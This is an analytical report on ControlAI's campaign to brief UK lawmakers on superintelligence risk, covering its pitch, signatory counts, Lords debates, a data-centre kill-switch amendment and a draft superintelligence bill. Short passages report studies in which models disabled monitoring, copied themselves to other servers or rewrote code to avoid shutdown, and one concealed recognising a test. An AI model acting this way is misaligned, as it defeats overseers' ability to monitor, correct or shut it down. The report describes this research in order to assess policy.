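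The names may also impress lawmakers less than she suggests. Miotti and colleagues report that politicians don't much care that someone once signed a statement, because they would expect a person who feared the death of everyone on Earth to keep talking about it. Hinton and Bengio have done so. It is less clear that the company heads have, and Miotti and colleagues complain that these executives soften their public language.

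### The rest of the pitch

García Martínez next uses the phrase "AI is grown, not built", from *The Compendium*, a 2024 text by Leahy, Alfour and others, to address a belief she sometimes meets, that if an AI system misbehaves, an engineer must have programmed it to. A lawmaker who thinks so will expect the company to find the faulty line of code and delete it. No such line exists, although the phrase understates how much developers shape a system by choosing its training data and rewarding the behaviour they want. She adds that companies are building both tools and agents, which pursue tasks with little human instruction.

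She chooses phrases like this partly because lawmakers who sign will have to repeat them when explaining their decision to colleagues and voters. They can't just say, "It was a compelling pitch from nice people." She keeps about 80 per cent of the pitch the same and experiments with the rest. Staffers are the best audience for a new argument because they ask more questions and readily admit when they haven't understood.

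The comparison with other industries is more of a formal argument. An engineer must prove that a bridge can hold several times its expected load, a drug company must put a medicine through several phases of trials, and a regulator must certify an aircraft before it carries passengers. If AI is comparably dangerous, its developers should also have to show that it is safe first. A lawmaker who disagrees has to argue either that the existing rules are excessive or that AI is different. García Martínez keeps the examples short because the conversation can easily turn to bridges and not return to AI.

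The comparison with bridges and medicines supports regulation better than prohibition, since regulators routinely approve both. It suited ControlAI's proposal in mid-2025, when García Martínez described a regulator that would issue three kinds of licence. Developers would need one to train any model using more than 10²⁵ calculations, firms would need one to make a licensed model more capable, and large cloud providers would need one and would have to know who their customers were. The regulator could also forbid some things, including superintelligence. To justify a ban, an advocate has to add that nobody can currently show superintelligence to be safe, which ControlAI believes but the comparison doesn't prove.

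Her evidence of loss of control was *Frontier Models are Capable of In-Context Scheming*, a 2024 paper by Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research that tests AI systems for deception. The researchers gave models a goal, often with an instruction to pursue it at all costs, and then let them discover facts such as their developers' plan to replace them. Some models tried to switch off their monitoring or copy themselves to another server. The tests show that models can devise and carry out such a strategy, but they don't measure how often models would do so without the strong instruction. García Martínez likes a video of under two minutes about the results, and an article about them in *The Times*.

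Campaigners now have newer examples. Torres's handout, the *AI Safety Briefing*, cites a test by Palisade Research in which an AI running a robot changed its own code so that a person couldn't turn it off. It also cites Anthropic's report that, in 29 per cent of safety audits, one of its models recognised that it was being tested but didn't say so. That finding helps advocates because it weakens the reassurance that companies will test their systems before release.

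Polls and press cuttings are meant to show lawmakers that voters care. In ControlAI's polling with YouGov, 79 per cent of the British public supported a national AI regulator, and 87 per cent wanted developers to prove that their systems were safe before release. García Martínez says lawmakers have mostly responded well to the polls, though some pay more attention to them than others. High agreement with a sensible-sounding rule doesn't mean that anyone will change their vote over it. The cuttings may have more effect during the meeting. García Martínez brings a selection of recent articles, and more often than not the lawmaker asks to keep them.

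After a lawmaker told her that awareness alone was no use, she also began telling lawmakers earlier in the meeting what they could do next. The request to sign comes at the end.

### What lawmakers say back

Torres wrote a one-page *Meeting Cheat Sheet* for his own use, with replies to eleven of the usual objections. The replies vary in quality, and several are adapted from García Martínez.

Some people say that the danger **sounds like science fiction**. The prepared reply is that the people who build AI are among those giving the warning, and that physicists went from discovering nuclear fission to Hiroshima in under seven years. This is a fair answer to someone who thinks only cranks worry about AI, but it doesn't explain how an AI system would kill anyone, and many technologies that sounded like science fiction have remained fiction. García Martínez more often heard a milder doubt from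 people who had found AI disappointing. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" She joked that a robot doing a backflip would do more than any polished pitch. By early 2026 she thought the pace of AI development was making the issue feel more immediate.

Others suspect that **company heads are hyping their product**. García Martínez's reply about Hinton is a good one, and she adds that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to speak publicly about the risks. This is strong evidence of sincerity, though sincere people can be mistaken. Torres's sheet goes further and says that executives who wanted investment would play the risks down. That doesn't follow, because a warning that a product may become powerful enough to threaten humanity also gives investors reason to think it may become extremely powerful.

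The sheet is weakest on disagreement among experts. It says that they disagree only about how large the risk is and how soon it will come, and that even the lowest estimate is 10 per cent, which it compares to boarding an aircraft with a one in ten chance of crashing. Many experts give much lower figures. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has dismissed the danger for years. The aircraft comparison would still be persuasive at 1 per cent, so the advocate gains little from the error and risks being caught in it.

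One lawmaker told García Martínez that if a company's AI posed unacceptable risks, the board would stop it, because "That is what boards are for!" She suggests asking whether boards always work perfectly. Most people say no, but the lawmaker had claimed only that the board would work in this case. The sheet instead gives the example of OpenAI's board, which it says tried to slow the company down and was overruled within days. When the board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, it accused him of not being consistently candid, so "slow down" is a generous summary. But he was back within five days, which shows how little a board may be able to do when staff and investors oppose it. It might be better to reply that competitors could continue even if a board stopped its own company.

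The defeatists are harder to answer. They say governments couldn't even control social media and can't get videos of suicides taken off the internet, so they couldn't manage something as powerful as AI. García Martínez agrees with them, but argues that the time to act is now because nobody can uninvent a technology after its release. That is a reason for governments to act early, but the defeatists doubt that governments can act at all. The answer leaves out that training the most powerful AI takes huge data centres and specialised chips, which are far easier for a government to find than a video. Torres's sheet proposes enforcing a treaty through the chip supply chain, but doesn't use this against the defeatists.

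On China, García Martínez tells people that racing to build something nobody understands is neither desirable nor inevitable. Torres's sheet adds that every country loses if any of them builds a superintelligence it can't control. It cites treaties that rivals have signed, such as the Cold War agreements on nuclear weapons and the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which show that hostile governments can reach agreements when it suits them. But negotiators could count missiles, and industry found substitutes for the chemicals, so a lawmaker could accept both precedents and still ask how anyone would verify a ban on superintelligence.

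### Why polite feedback is weak evidence

Almost every lawmaker García Martínez met was pleasant to her, but she puts little weight on that. Lawmakers and their staff don't say, "I think this is stupid." They spend much of their time with people who want something from them, and being friendly is easy. So she looks for actions, such as offering an introduction, sponsoring an event in Parliament or, above all, signing the campaign statement, which about one in three had done by May 2025. During the meeting, she also pays attention to when a lawmaker writes something down, rather than to what they write.

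Discouraging feedback also misled her at times. When ControlAI first showed the statement to some staffers and MPs, they all told her, wrongly, that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". They may have been predicting how cautious their colleagues would be, which is hard even for people who work in Parliament. She concluded that she should ask how many people an opinion comes from, and demand much more evidence before changing a message she cares about than before changing a minor detail. That worked well here, but an advocate could use the same rule to ignore everyone who correctly says the message is bad.

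### Emails from constituents

ControlAI's website also helps members of the public write to their own representatives. By January 2026, more than 30,000 people had sent over 160,000 messages, and the total later passed 200,000. Miotti and colleagues say that most of the messages went to lawmakers in the United States. When ControlAI emails its 180,000 subscribers to ask them to do this kind of thing, about 2 per cent do, or some 3,600 people.

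In Britain the numbers are much smaller. UK subscribers had sent a little over 10,000 emails by May 2026, and the Torchbearer members estimate that these directly produced between five and ten signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. García Martínez gives the emails more credit, saying they made the problem more prominent once the campaign had 40 or 50 supporters, at about the time when meetings became easier to get. Both accounts could be true, because an MP who agrees to a meeting after several constituents write, and signs at the end of it, will look like a success for the briefing. But most of the emails came in the second half of 2025 or later, so they can't explain the early signatures, and peers have no constituents to write to them.

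Emails about superintelligence also compete with other messages for staff time. mySociety's *New report* (2025), an analysis of 5,400 messages sent to UK representatives through the charity's website, separates campaigning from casework, in which constituents ask for help with their own problems. The same few staffers usually handle both. One reader told García Martínez that their MP's office sometimes sent only an automatic reply, and at other times a sympathetic one that promised nothing and might have been written by a chatbot. A PauseAI volunteer answered that an office may ignore one person but will eventually notice many people who write every week. About 2,000 ControlAI supporters have agreed to spend five minutes a week on small actions of this kind.

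### Volunteers who hold their own meetings

Some supporters meet lawmakers themselves. Constituents get meetings more easily than strangers do. Both Torchbearer and PauseAI offer coaching. In *Congressional Briefing Printouts*, Torres (2026) shares the materials he prepared for meetings in Washington so that other volunteers can use them.

Torres's one-page plan is for a 30-minute briefing. The volunteer spends two minutes on introductions, five on the people who are worried, seven on how AI works, eight on solutions, and the last eight on questions and requests. Torres tells volunteers not to "lead with doom", although in the first few minutes they show a list of people who signed a statement about extinction. He asks for more than García Martínez's UK statement does: a classified briefing from the US intelligence services, a prohibition on superintelligence under existing national security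 powers, and a treaty with an inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy.

The materials also show how errors can arise as a method passes from person to person. Torres describes García Martínez's 140 meetings as "congressional briefings", but they took place in Britain. A volunteer who relies on Torres's summary could easily tell an American staffer that one in three members of Congress took a public stance after such a meeting, a result nobody has found.

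A script also can't supply experience. García Martínez compares briefing lawmakers to tennis, which she has read about and watched, though she still misses half her serves. She thinks advocates learn through practice to notice when a listener has lost interest and to choose an example that might bring them back. ControlAI's British results come from about three full-time advisers who constantly brief lawmakers. The Torchbearer members plan to study volunteers separately to find out how much of that success is due to the method and how much to the people using it.

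## What did the UK signatories agree to?

British lawmakers who sign up at the end of a briefing endorse a four-sentence statement. ControlAI publishes it on its website above the names of its supporters, who join by sending an email. The statement begins by reporting that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies have said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The next two sentences state that specialised AI systems, for instance in science and medicine, help the economy and public services, whereas "Superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security." Finally, the signatories declare that the UK can enjoy the benefits of AI and limit the risks if it keeps "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

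### What a supporter affirms

The word "extinction" appears only where the text reports what other people have said. That report is accurate, and a lawmaker can accept it without agreeing with the experts. Similarly, an MP who expects most farms to survive might still sign a letter that begins "Farmers' leaders have warned of ruin" to help win a better subsidy. On a strict reading, then, supporters have not said that AI could kill everyone, or even that preventing this should be a global priority.

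The strict reading probably understates the signatories' concern. Few politicians would sign a warning they thought was silly, because a journalist or constituent might ask them about it. Most supporters presumably take the warning seriously, though the statement doesn't show how seriously. The staffers who told García Martínez that nobody would sign a text containing "extinction" were wrong about this text. But we can't tell from the signature count whether as many lawmakers would say in their own words that AI could cause human extinction.

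Supporters do assert the claim about security themselves, and it is the strongest claim in the statement because it uses "would" rather than "could". But the sentence doesn't define superintelligence or explain how it would compromise security, so people can agree with it whether they fear that a machine will escape human control or that China will build one first. It also doesn't commit anyone to the view that superintelligence is coming.

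A reader of García Martínez's *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat* found the statement wordy and not forceful enough. The reader said that someone skimming it may miss the contrast between specialised and superintelligent AI, and asked whether a specialised system that beats people at its one task is already superintelligent in a sense. The reader also wondered whether ControlAI had chosen a slightly academic tone to avoid sounding like activists.

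The promise in the last sentence comes from Labour's 2024 manifesto, in which the party pledged binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. The government still hadn't delivered it in September 2026, when Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation, was collecting signatures for *Tell Andy Burnham to regulate AI*, a petition to the new prime minister. So it doesn't take much courage for Labour MPs who support ControlAI's statement to ask their own government for something they stood for election on, or for opposition members to remind it of an unkept promise. Open Rights Group wants regulation mainly to protect human rights, for example by banning AI that claims to predict crime, so wanting the promise kept is little evidence of anyone's view of superintelligence.

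The sentence also does not specify what the regulation must do. A duty to test models before release would satisfy it, and so would the licensing system that ControlAI proposed in 2025. The signatories did not call for a ban, although someone who believed that superintelligence would compromise global security might be expected to want one. ControlAI's later text for Germany includes a call for a prohibition.

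### How ControlAI and the press describe supporters

When Lord Goldsmith, a former Conservative environment minister, became the 90th supporter in November 2025, ControlAI (2025) announced that he was "acknowledging the extinction threat posed by AI". Supporting the statement didn't commit him to that view, though he may well hold it. ControlAI's page about its British work also describes the campaign as one "on preventing extinction risk from AI". Miotti (2026) is closer to the statement's text when he writes of lawmakers "recognizing superintelligence as a national security threat".

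Journalists have disagreed about the campaign's purpose. *More than 100 UK lawmakers call for AI regulation* (Hersey, 2025) had a headline about preventing extinction risk, but reported that the lawmakers wanted the legislation the government had promised. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* described a dispute about regulation and lobbying. In *Fortune*, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that more than 125 lawmakers backed a campaign for the government to recognise the threat formally. The statement contains no such request, though one of its leading supporters told Ahmed that she wanted this.

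The statement's opening has misled at least one newspaper. In *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*, The Epoch Times originally reported that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported ControlAI's campaign. It later corrected this, because the two scientists had only signed the 2023 warning that the campaign cites. It is fair to say that the campaign's supporters think superintelligence would endanger national and global security, want binding rules for the most powerful AI, and are willing to say so in a statement that opens with a sentence about extinction.

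### From the first names to 125

The first signatures were the hardest to get, because García Martínez had no names to show hesitant lawmakers and the first to sign took the greatest risk of looking odd. After about ten supporters, the list grew steadily with the number of briefings. At 40 or 50, she says, growth sped up because supporters began introducing her to colleagues and MPs saw people they trusted on the list.

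The published counts fit this account until the end of 2025. If one in three of the lawmakers García Martínez had briefed by mid-May of that year had signed, ControlAI had roughly two dozen supporters at that point. It announced 85 in early November and 90 less than a week later, and passed 100 in the second week of December. It therefore gained an average of about eleven supporters a month from May to early November, and gained them faster in the weeks that followed.

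Signatures then came in more slowly. Alfour gave a figure of 112 in February 2026 and ControlAI reported 125 on 5 May, an increase of about five a month. Ahmed still gave the figure as "more than 125" at the end of July, and ControlAI still had "over 125" on its home page in August, the latest figure it has published. The slowdown had already begun when García Martínez wrote in February that the message was "spreading faster and faster", though she was thinking partly of speeches and questions in Parliament, which did increase that winter.

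The published total stayed at "over 125" for three months. The most receptive lawmakers may have signed first. ControlAI had also begun asking its existing supporters to do more, which left its three British advisers less time to find new ones. It is also possible that nobody had updated the page.

Even the total of 125 supporters is slightly hard to check. In mid-May 2026 ControlAI's list had 121 entries, but one MP, Kim Johnson, appeared twice, so it named 120 people: 44 MPs, 44 peers and 32 members of the devolved legislatures. A study of the campaign by lgonza and a co-author, published that month, reported 93 supporters at Westminster and 32 elsewhere. The five people missing from the list must therefore be MPs or peers. The most likely explanation is that the public list lagged behind ControlAI's own records.

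The count is also cumulative. Scotland and Wales held elections on 7 May 2026, and nine days later the page still listed all 32 supporters from the devolved legislatures. Unless ControlAI removes people who retire or lose their seats, the count will include former lawmakers.

### Who signed

The 44 named MPs are 6.8 per cent of the 650 in the House of Commons. The 44 peers are 5 to 6 per cent of the House of Lords, whose size changes often, if it has between 750 and 860 members. The share was higher in the Scottish Parliament and the Senedd, where 16 of 129 members (12 per cent) and nine of 60 (15 per cent) had signed before the May elections. In the Northern Ireland Assembly, seven of 90 members (8 per cent) had signed. These 32 members of the devolved legislatures would not have a vote on the law that the statement calls for, because it would have to pass at Westminster.

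lgonza and the co-author say that ControlAI has reached about 8.9 per cent of "all parliamentarians". They don't give the total they divided by, but 125 is 8.9 per cent of about 1,400, which is too few people even for the Commons and Lords together on most counts, and far too few once the devolved legislatures are included. Dividing 125 by the roughly 1,700 members of all five bodies gives about 7 per cent. Counting only Westminster, 93 supporters out of some 1,450 members is a little over 6 per cent.

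ControlAI calls its supporters cross-party, and eight parties have at least one MP on the list. The shares differ enormously:

| Party | Seats won in 2024 | MPs on the list, May 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 411 | 25 | 6% |
| Conservative | 121 | 3 | 2% |
| Liberal Democrat | 72 | 1 | 1% |
| Scottish National Party | 9 | 5 | 56% |
| Plaid Cymru | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Green | 4 | 4 | 100% |
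| SDLP | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Alliance | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| All others, including Reform UK | 26 | 0 | 0% |

Every Plaid Cymru MP and all four Greens elected in 2024 signed. The five small parties on the list won 20 seats and supplied 15 of the 44 names. García Martínez found that a lawmaker's party made little difference to how a meeting felt, but party seems to matter a good deal to who signs, or perhaps to who agrees to meet her. The Liberal Democrats are the oddest case, because only one of their 72 MPs signed even though their peer Lord Clement-Jones is among the campaign's most prominent supporters. Conservatives are better represented among signatories in the Lords than in the Commons, with about 17 of the 44 peers.

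Much of the list's prestige comes from former ministers and officials. They include former defence secretary Des Browne, former culture secretary Sir John Whittingdale, former head of the civil service Lord Butler, and Anneliese Dodds, who attended cabinet until she resigned in 2025. No member of the UK cabinet was on the list in May 2026, and ministers could hardly join while the government resisted the law. Since 2024, Labour had temporarily suspended at least four of its 25 signatories, including John McDonnell and Rachael Maskell, from the parliamentary party for rebelling on other issues.

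This is roughly what you would expect if people sign when they have little to lose, but there are exceptions. In 2024, Bob Blackman became chair of the 1922 Committee, which represents Conservative backbenchers. Claire Hanna leads the SDLP, and Naomi Long was leader of the Alliance Party and Northern Ireland's justice minister when her name appeared.

Supporters' own statements vary more than the shared text suggests. In an endorsement on ControlAI's home page, Browne warned that the risks could be "catastrophic—even existential", and he included misuse by people among the causes. Browne (2026) has since called for a prohibition, which he considers "something on which all governments should be able to agree". A Labour supporter wrote in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) that the promised bill should make the pursuit of superintelligence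 illegal, with the government's AI Security Institute as the regulator.

Viscount Camrose, a former AI minister, wants milder measures. According to City AM, he called for binding global rules with "tripwires" for very powerful models, which would require developers to test the models and fit them with off switches. Goldsmith told the same paper that governments were far behind the companies even as "very senior figures in AI are blowing the whistle".

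Baroness Berger, a former Labour MP whom Ahmed describes as leading the campaign's push in Parliament, first complained to him that Britain relies on American and Chinese models and is being left behind. She also told him that companies were racing towards superintelligence despite admitting that it could be an existential threat. She said success would include "serious and significant investment in U.K. sovereign AI capabilities" as well as guardrails. Nothing in the statement conflicts with those goals, and signing it does not show that all 125 supporters want AI to slow down.

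### From one in three to one in two

García Martínez reported in May 2025 that one in three of the lawmakers she met had supported the statement when asked. A year later, lgonza and a co-author put the conversion rate at about 48.5 per cent. Both disclose that they belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff helped to found, and that ControlAI supplied some of their data and commented on their draft.

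The later rate leaves out lawmakers who supported the cause before their meeting and anyone who signed without a meeting, whether by email or in person before the conversation started. That makes it a fairer measure, because the briefing hadn't persuaded these people.

It also limits how many signatures the briefings can explain. ControlAI had held a little over 160 meetings. Even if each had been a first briefing for a lawmaker who hadn't yet signed, 48.5 per cent of those lawmakers would be about 80 people. At least 45 of the 125 signatories, more than a third, must have signed in some other way. So lgonza and the co-author can't be quite right that the signatories "came from" those meetings. Constituents' emails account for perhaps five to ten. Many of the rest probably heard about the campaign from colleagues, since García Martínez mentions people who became involved before ControlAI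 had contacted them.

Some of the rise from one in three may reflect lawmakers who signed long after their briefing. A lawmaker briefed in April 2025 who signed that September would have counted as a refusal in May and as a success a year later. If nobody signed late, the ninety or so briefings after May 2025 would have produced about 55 signatures, a rate of around 60 per cent. That would fit García Martínez's claim that other supporters' names made it easier to say yes. An outsider would need the date of each briefing and signature to tell the two explanations apart, and ControlAI hasn't published those dates.

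MPs seem harder to persuade than other lawmakers. Of García Martínez's 140 introductory briefings up to February 2026, 42 per cent (about 59) were for MPs, 35 per cent (about 49) for peers and 22 per cent (about 31) for devolved members. The May list has about 0.75 signatures per briefing for MPs, 0.9 for peers and slightly more than 1 for devolved members. These aren't conversion rates, since some signatories never had a briefing and her colleagues held other briefings, but the gap is probably real. It may be because MPs have to consider party whips and, unlike peers, voters.

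### Too few MPs, and too mild?

In February 2026, a critic of Alfour's article on persuasion counted 35 MPs among the 112 supporters and called this unimpressive. The rest sat in the Lords, which can delay most laws but rarely block them, or in legislatures that wouldn't vote on the matter. Alfour replied that the critic had overlooked the 150 briefings and two debates in the Lords. He also said he had cited the number to show that the policy experts who warned him to avoid the subject were wrong, and had never offered it as a measure of impact.

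That answers the experts well but the critic less well, since the critic wanted to know whether the method could change the law. MPs' share of supporters has since risen from 31 per cent in February to 37 per cent in May. Another reader asked whether ten times the money could bring in 350 MPs, a majority of the Commons. If ControlAI briefed all 650 MPs and 48.5 per cent signed, its current conversion rate, it would have 315, eleven short of a majority. The MPs who have so far ignored its emails are probably less receptive than those who answered, so the real total would be lower.

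The complaint about the statement's wording is that lawmakers have agreed to much less than ControlAI wants. García Martínez replies that the statement was meant to raise awareness and build a coalition, and that she could make the case for a prohibition once lawmakers understood the problem better. She advises campaigners to decide which parts of a proposal are essential and not to lose agreement over minor ones. ControlAI kept the word "extinction" and left out the ban, at least for now. Someone who had worked in policy told García Martínez that getting a politician to put such an uncertain subject on the agenda can itself be a success, even if the politician won't go as far as a campaigner would like.

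Some evidence suggests that supporters were willing to go further. In September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers signed a separate letter asking the prime minister to back a ban on superintelligence. Stan names five of them, and four (Butler, McDonnell, Goldsmith and the former Northern Ireland first minister Arlene Foster) had been on ControlAI's list in May. Five well-known names are a poor sample, but if most of the other signatories were also on the list, well over half of the campaign's supporters at Westminster have now asked for a ban as well as regulation.

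## What has the UK Parliament done since?

In September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to ask for a ban on superintelligence. Three days earlier, the Labour MP Alex Sobel had introduced a bill to prohibit it, which ControlAI drafted. The House of Commons gave him leave to introduce the bill, but MPs usually grant leave without a vote, and it doesn't commit anyone to supporting the text. Almost everything else Parliament has done about superintelligence since late 2025 has been discussion.

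Much of Parliament's activity since has taken place in the House of Lords, in a format called a question for short debate. One peer puts a question to the government, others speak for a few minutes each, and a minister replies, with no vote. The format helps campaigners because the minister has to state a position, and the answer goes into Hansard, the official record.

### The first exchanges

In November 2025 Baroness Lloyd, a technology minister, answered a written question about what powers the government was considering over superintelligent AI that threatened national security. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), she replied that there was considerable uncertainty about superintelligence, but that people must take the possibility seriously. She then pointed to the rules that already applied to AI.

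MPs debated AI safety on 10 December in Westminster Hall, a second debating room where the Commons discusses subjects without deciding them. PauseAI was involved as well as ControlAI. The MP who opened the debate thanked two people from PauseAI for helping with the preparation, and also thanked the writer of the book *Driven to Extinction*, according to Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes Hansard. One speech in Westminster Brief's transcript covered both the fear that people might never get AI back under control and the amount of electricity that data centres use. Later debates also mixed these subjects.

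### Lord Fairfax's debate

On 8 January 2026 Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative peer, repeated ControlAI's takeover message almost exactly and thanked the organisation for helping him prepare. He told the Lords that companies were building something more intelligent than people, that it would not let anyone switch it off, and that there might be only five years to act. He asked the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence poses an extinction threat, to prevent its development in the UK, and to champion an international agreement to prohibit it. Leahy had made the same three requests to the Canadian committee about five weeks earlier.

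Fairfax's formal question was more cautious than his speech. In it, he quoted the head of MI5, who had warned of "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control". This was a shrewd choice, because a minister would find it hard to dismiss MI5 as alarmist.

Three of the twelve members who spoke before the minister mentioned extinction, according to Parallel Parliament (2026): Fairfax, Lord Goldsmith and Baroness Ritchie, a Labour peer who credited ControlAI's briefings for her understanding that nobody had a technical solution in sight. Several others feared a loss of control but did not say that it would kill everyone. Baroness Cass thought Fairfax's figure of five years might be optimistic.

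Peers raised many other worries in the rest of the debate. Lord Colgrain spoke about deepfakes and fraud, and complained that businesses were stuck waiting for rules the government had promised. Baroness Foster called superintelligence the riskiest type of AI, but also raised the danger of talking teddy bears. Baroness Kidron was more concerned that Britain was growing dependent on American technology firms, citing a new £240 million defence contract with Palantir. In her view, AI will escape control because people have designed systems in which "no one is responsible", not because it suddenly becomes clever. Her argument is a serious alternative to the message about AI takeover, and it supports audits and British suppliers rather than the ban Fairfax wanted.

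Baroness Bennett, a Green peer, was the only open sceptic. She thought there was a lot of hype about human-level AI and doubted that today's language models would lead to it. She talked instead about a power cut that had hit 45,000 households in Berlin, arguing that a society that relies on AI also relies on the power supply. All four Green MPs elected in 2024 are on the campaign's list, so the party evidently has more than one view.

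Lord Leong, replying for the government, said that the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI, had examined more than 30 models, and that up to £15 million would go to research on keeping AI controllable. He said that existing regulators should deal with most AI at the point where people use it. Lord Clement-Jones interrupted to ask whether this gave a free pass to the companies that develop general AI. Leong asked in reply at which level the government should regulate, and later said that, in his personal view, covering everything in one AI bill would be very difficult. But Labour's manifesto had promised rules only for the companies that make the most powerful models. Leong neither accepted nor rejected Fairfax's three requests.

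### Lord Hunt's debate

Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, raised superintelligence at question time on 26 January. The minister wouldn't speculate about future legislation, according to Westminster Brief. Baroness Harding, a Conservative, repeated her suggestion from Fairfax's debate that a commission should decide what superintelligence should be allowed to do before anybody could build it. Her model was the inquiry into the ethics of embryo research that the government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to lead in 1982. Warnock's committee recommended a limit of 14 days on experiments with human embryos, at a time when scientists could keep one alive for only about two days.

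The precedent is a good answer to the claim that Parliament can't regulate a technology that doesn't exist yet. It is less helpful to anyone who wants a complete ban, because Warnock's committee allowed research up to the limit.

Three days later, Hunt led a debate on whether the government would propose an international moratorium on superintelligence. He too thanked ControlAI. In the transcript (Parallel Parliament, 2026), five of the ten members who spoke before the minister appear to support a moratorium, four appear to oppose one, and one appears to think it desirable but not yet achievable.

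Hunt warned of both misuse and AI takeover. He quoted Dario Amodei on the danger that individuals could make biological weapons, and the AI Security Institute on a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control" in the worst case. Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, listed the most dangers, from permanent surveillance to an AI that eliminates people because they are in its way, and called a moratorium and binding international rules the only hope. Foster asked ministers to acknowledge the extinction risk as a national security priority. The Bishop of Hereford, drawing on Thomas Aquinas, argued that good decisions need wisdom and love as well as intelligence, and that a moratorium should last until machines had these virtues and people could safely shut them down.

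Clement-Jones, the other supporter, argued that officials can't regulate how people use something more intelligent than the regulator. He also told the House that more than 100 parliamentarians backed ControlAI's UK campaign, and that its proposals included a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence. Both claims were accurate, but those parliamentarians had supported a statement in favour of binding regulation. A peer who heard the two claims together could easily have concluded that a hundred colleagues wanted a ban.

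The disagreement was mostly about whether a moratorium could work. Baroness Neville-Jones, a former security minister, said it would be highly desirable, but that the United States would stand in the way while Donald Trump was president. She proposed that Britain meanwhile require companies to report what they were developing. Lord Tarassenko, an engineer, had consulted colleagues at the AI Security Institute and thought nobody could enforce a moratorium. He wanted the government to consult on a law for the next generation of general-purpose models, and on whether to let the institute compel companies to open their models for testing, which then required their consent. Lord Patel also thought moratoriums would fail, and worried about losing discoveries in medicine and energy.

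Lord Markham, a Conservative, argued that North Korea had managed to get nuclear weapons even though they need enormous, visible facilities, and that a rogue state or terrorist group could develop superintelligence much more secretly. He feared a "one-sided moratorium" because the first to build it might win everything, but Hunt had asked for an international one. Markham also underestimated how hard the work is to hide. Goldsmith had pointed out three weeks earlier that the most advanced AI depends on scarce chips in very large data centres, which governments could monitor. Markham took the danger of misaligned AI seriously but still concluded that the West shouldn't restrict itself, which is the reaction critics of the takeover message expect from politicians.

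Lord Stevenson, from Hunt's party, asked the minister to confirm that the government had no plan to suppress superintelligence. He was more interested in whether Ofcom, the communications regulator, could cope with AI when it was already struggling to enforce the Online Safety Act.

Baroness Lloyd's reply satisfied neither Hunt nor Stevenson, because she didn't say whether the government was for or against a moratorium. She listed the institute's work, including its efforts to track abilities that would help AI evade human control. She said the government was prepared to take further action, but that she was "unable to speculate on any further legislation". She ended by arguing that Britain would be safest if it was competitive in AI, which weighs against a moratorium.

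### A kill switch for data centres

In the January debate, Goldsmith asked whether data centres should have emergency shutdown mechanisms, as nuclear power plants do. By March, Sobel had turned the idea into an amendment with ControlAI's help. New clause 12 (NC12) would have added the proposal to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government bill that requires essential services such as hospitals, energy and transport to manage cyber threats.

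ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes a last-resort power for the Secretary of State to direct data centres in the UK to shut down in an AI security or operational emergency. The amendment also defined superintelligence, in the same words as the Canadian campaign statement, as AI that can compromise national security on its own, escape human oversight and upend international stability. ControlAI thought this might become the first definition of superintelligence in any law.

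The clause addresses a concern about AI takeover through a security measure. Its definition is written for a machine that people can't control, but the power would be just as useful if criminals were using rented computers to attack the electricity grid. Sobel made both arguments to *The Telegraph*, warning of co-ordinated cyberattacks on infrastructure and of superintelligent AI that could do as much harm as a nuclear strike. An MP who considered the second danger absurd could have signed because of the first. This probably made it easier to find sponsors from three parties. It also makes sponsorship weak evidence that an MP believes AI could take over.

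A shutdown power would also be of limited use against the kind of system it defines. Most of the computers that run the leading models are abroad, and a system able to escape human oversight might well have copied itself to some of them before a minister gave the order. Closing a data centre would also cut off everyone else who depends on it. The power would be more useful against a less capable system still confined to British machines, which may be the more likely emergency.

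NC12 has not given ministers this power. In September, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) still described what the cyber bill "will" do. In November, a Commons committee listed the "power to stop" among the gaps in Britain's AI safeguards.

### The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

ControlAI wrote its bill with support from Daniel Greenberg, a lawyer who specialises in drafting legislation, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Sobel introduced it on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech in favour of a new law. He told the Commons that superintelligence would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", according to Pinsent Masons, and urged MPs to "take back control", borrowing the Brexit campaign's slogan.

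Even the title of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* is a sign of how far the campaign had moved towards the security message. The draft covers any AI system that can seriously damage the UK's security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. It doesn't contain the word "extinction" or the usual definition of superintelligence as AI that outperforms people at nearly everything.

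This definition is more practical for a court, which could hear evidence about whether a machine could defeat the police but would struggle to decide whether it was better than people at all cognitive tasks. It also doesn't require proof that the system would disobey anyone, since the ability is enough. But the definition covers some systems that few people would call superintelligent. A specialised hacking system that could disable military communications might qualify, even if it could do nothing else.

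It would be an offence to develop such a system, or help to, either intentionally or through reckless disregard of the risk. It would also be an offence to deploy or operate one. It would be no defence that the work was meant to bring benefits, or that the company had followed a voluntary safety code. Individuals could go to prison for life, and companies could be fined £18 million or 10 per cent of their worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. A court would normally have to order that the model be destroyed.

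The draft would affect companies well before they reached superintelligence, because it also targets what it calls precursors:

- **Resources.** The largest suppliers of computing power for AI would have to record who their customers were, how much they used and, as far as the supplier knew, what for.
- **Skills.** The Home Secretary would set precautions to stop AI from getting materially better, without human direction, at hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money or developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons.
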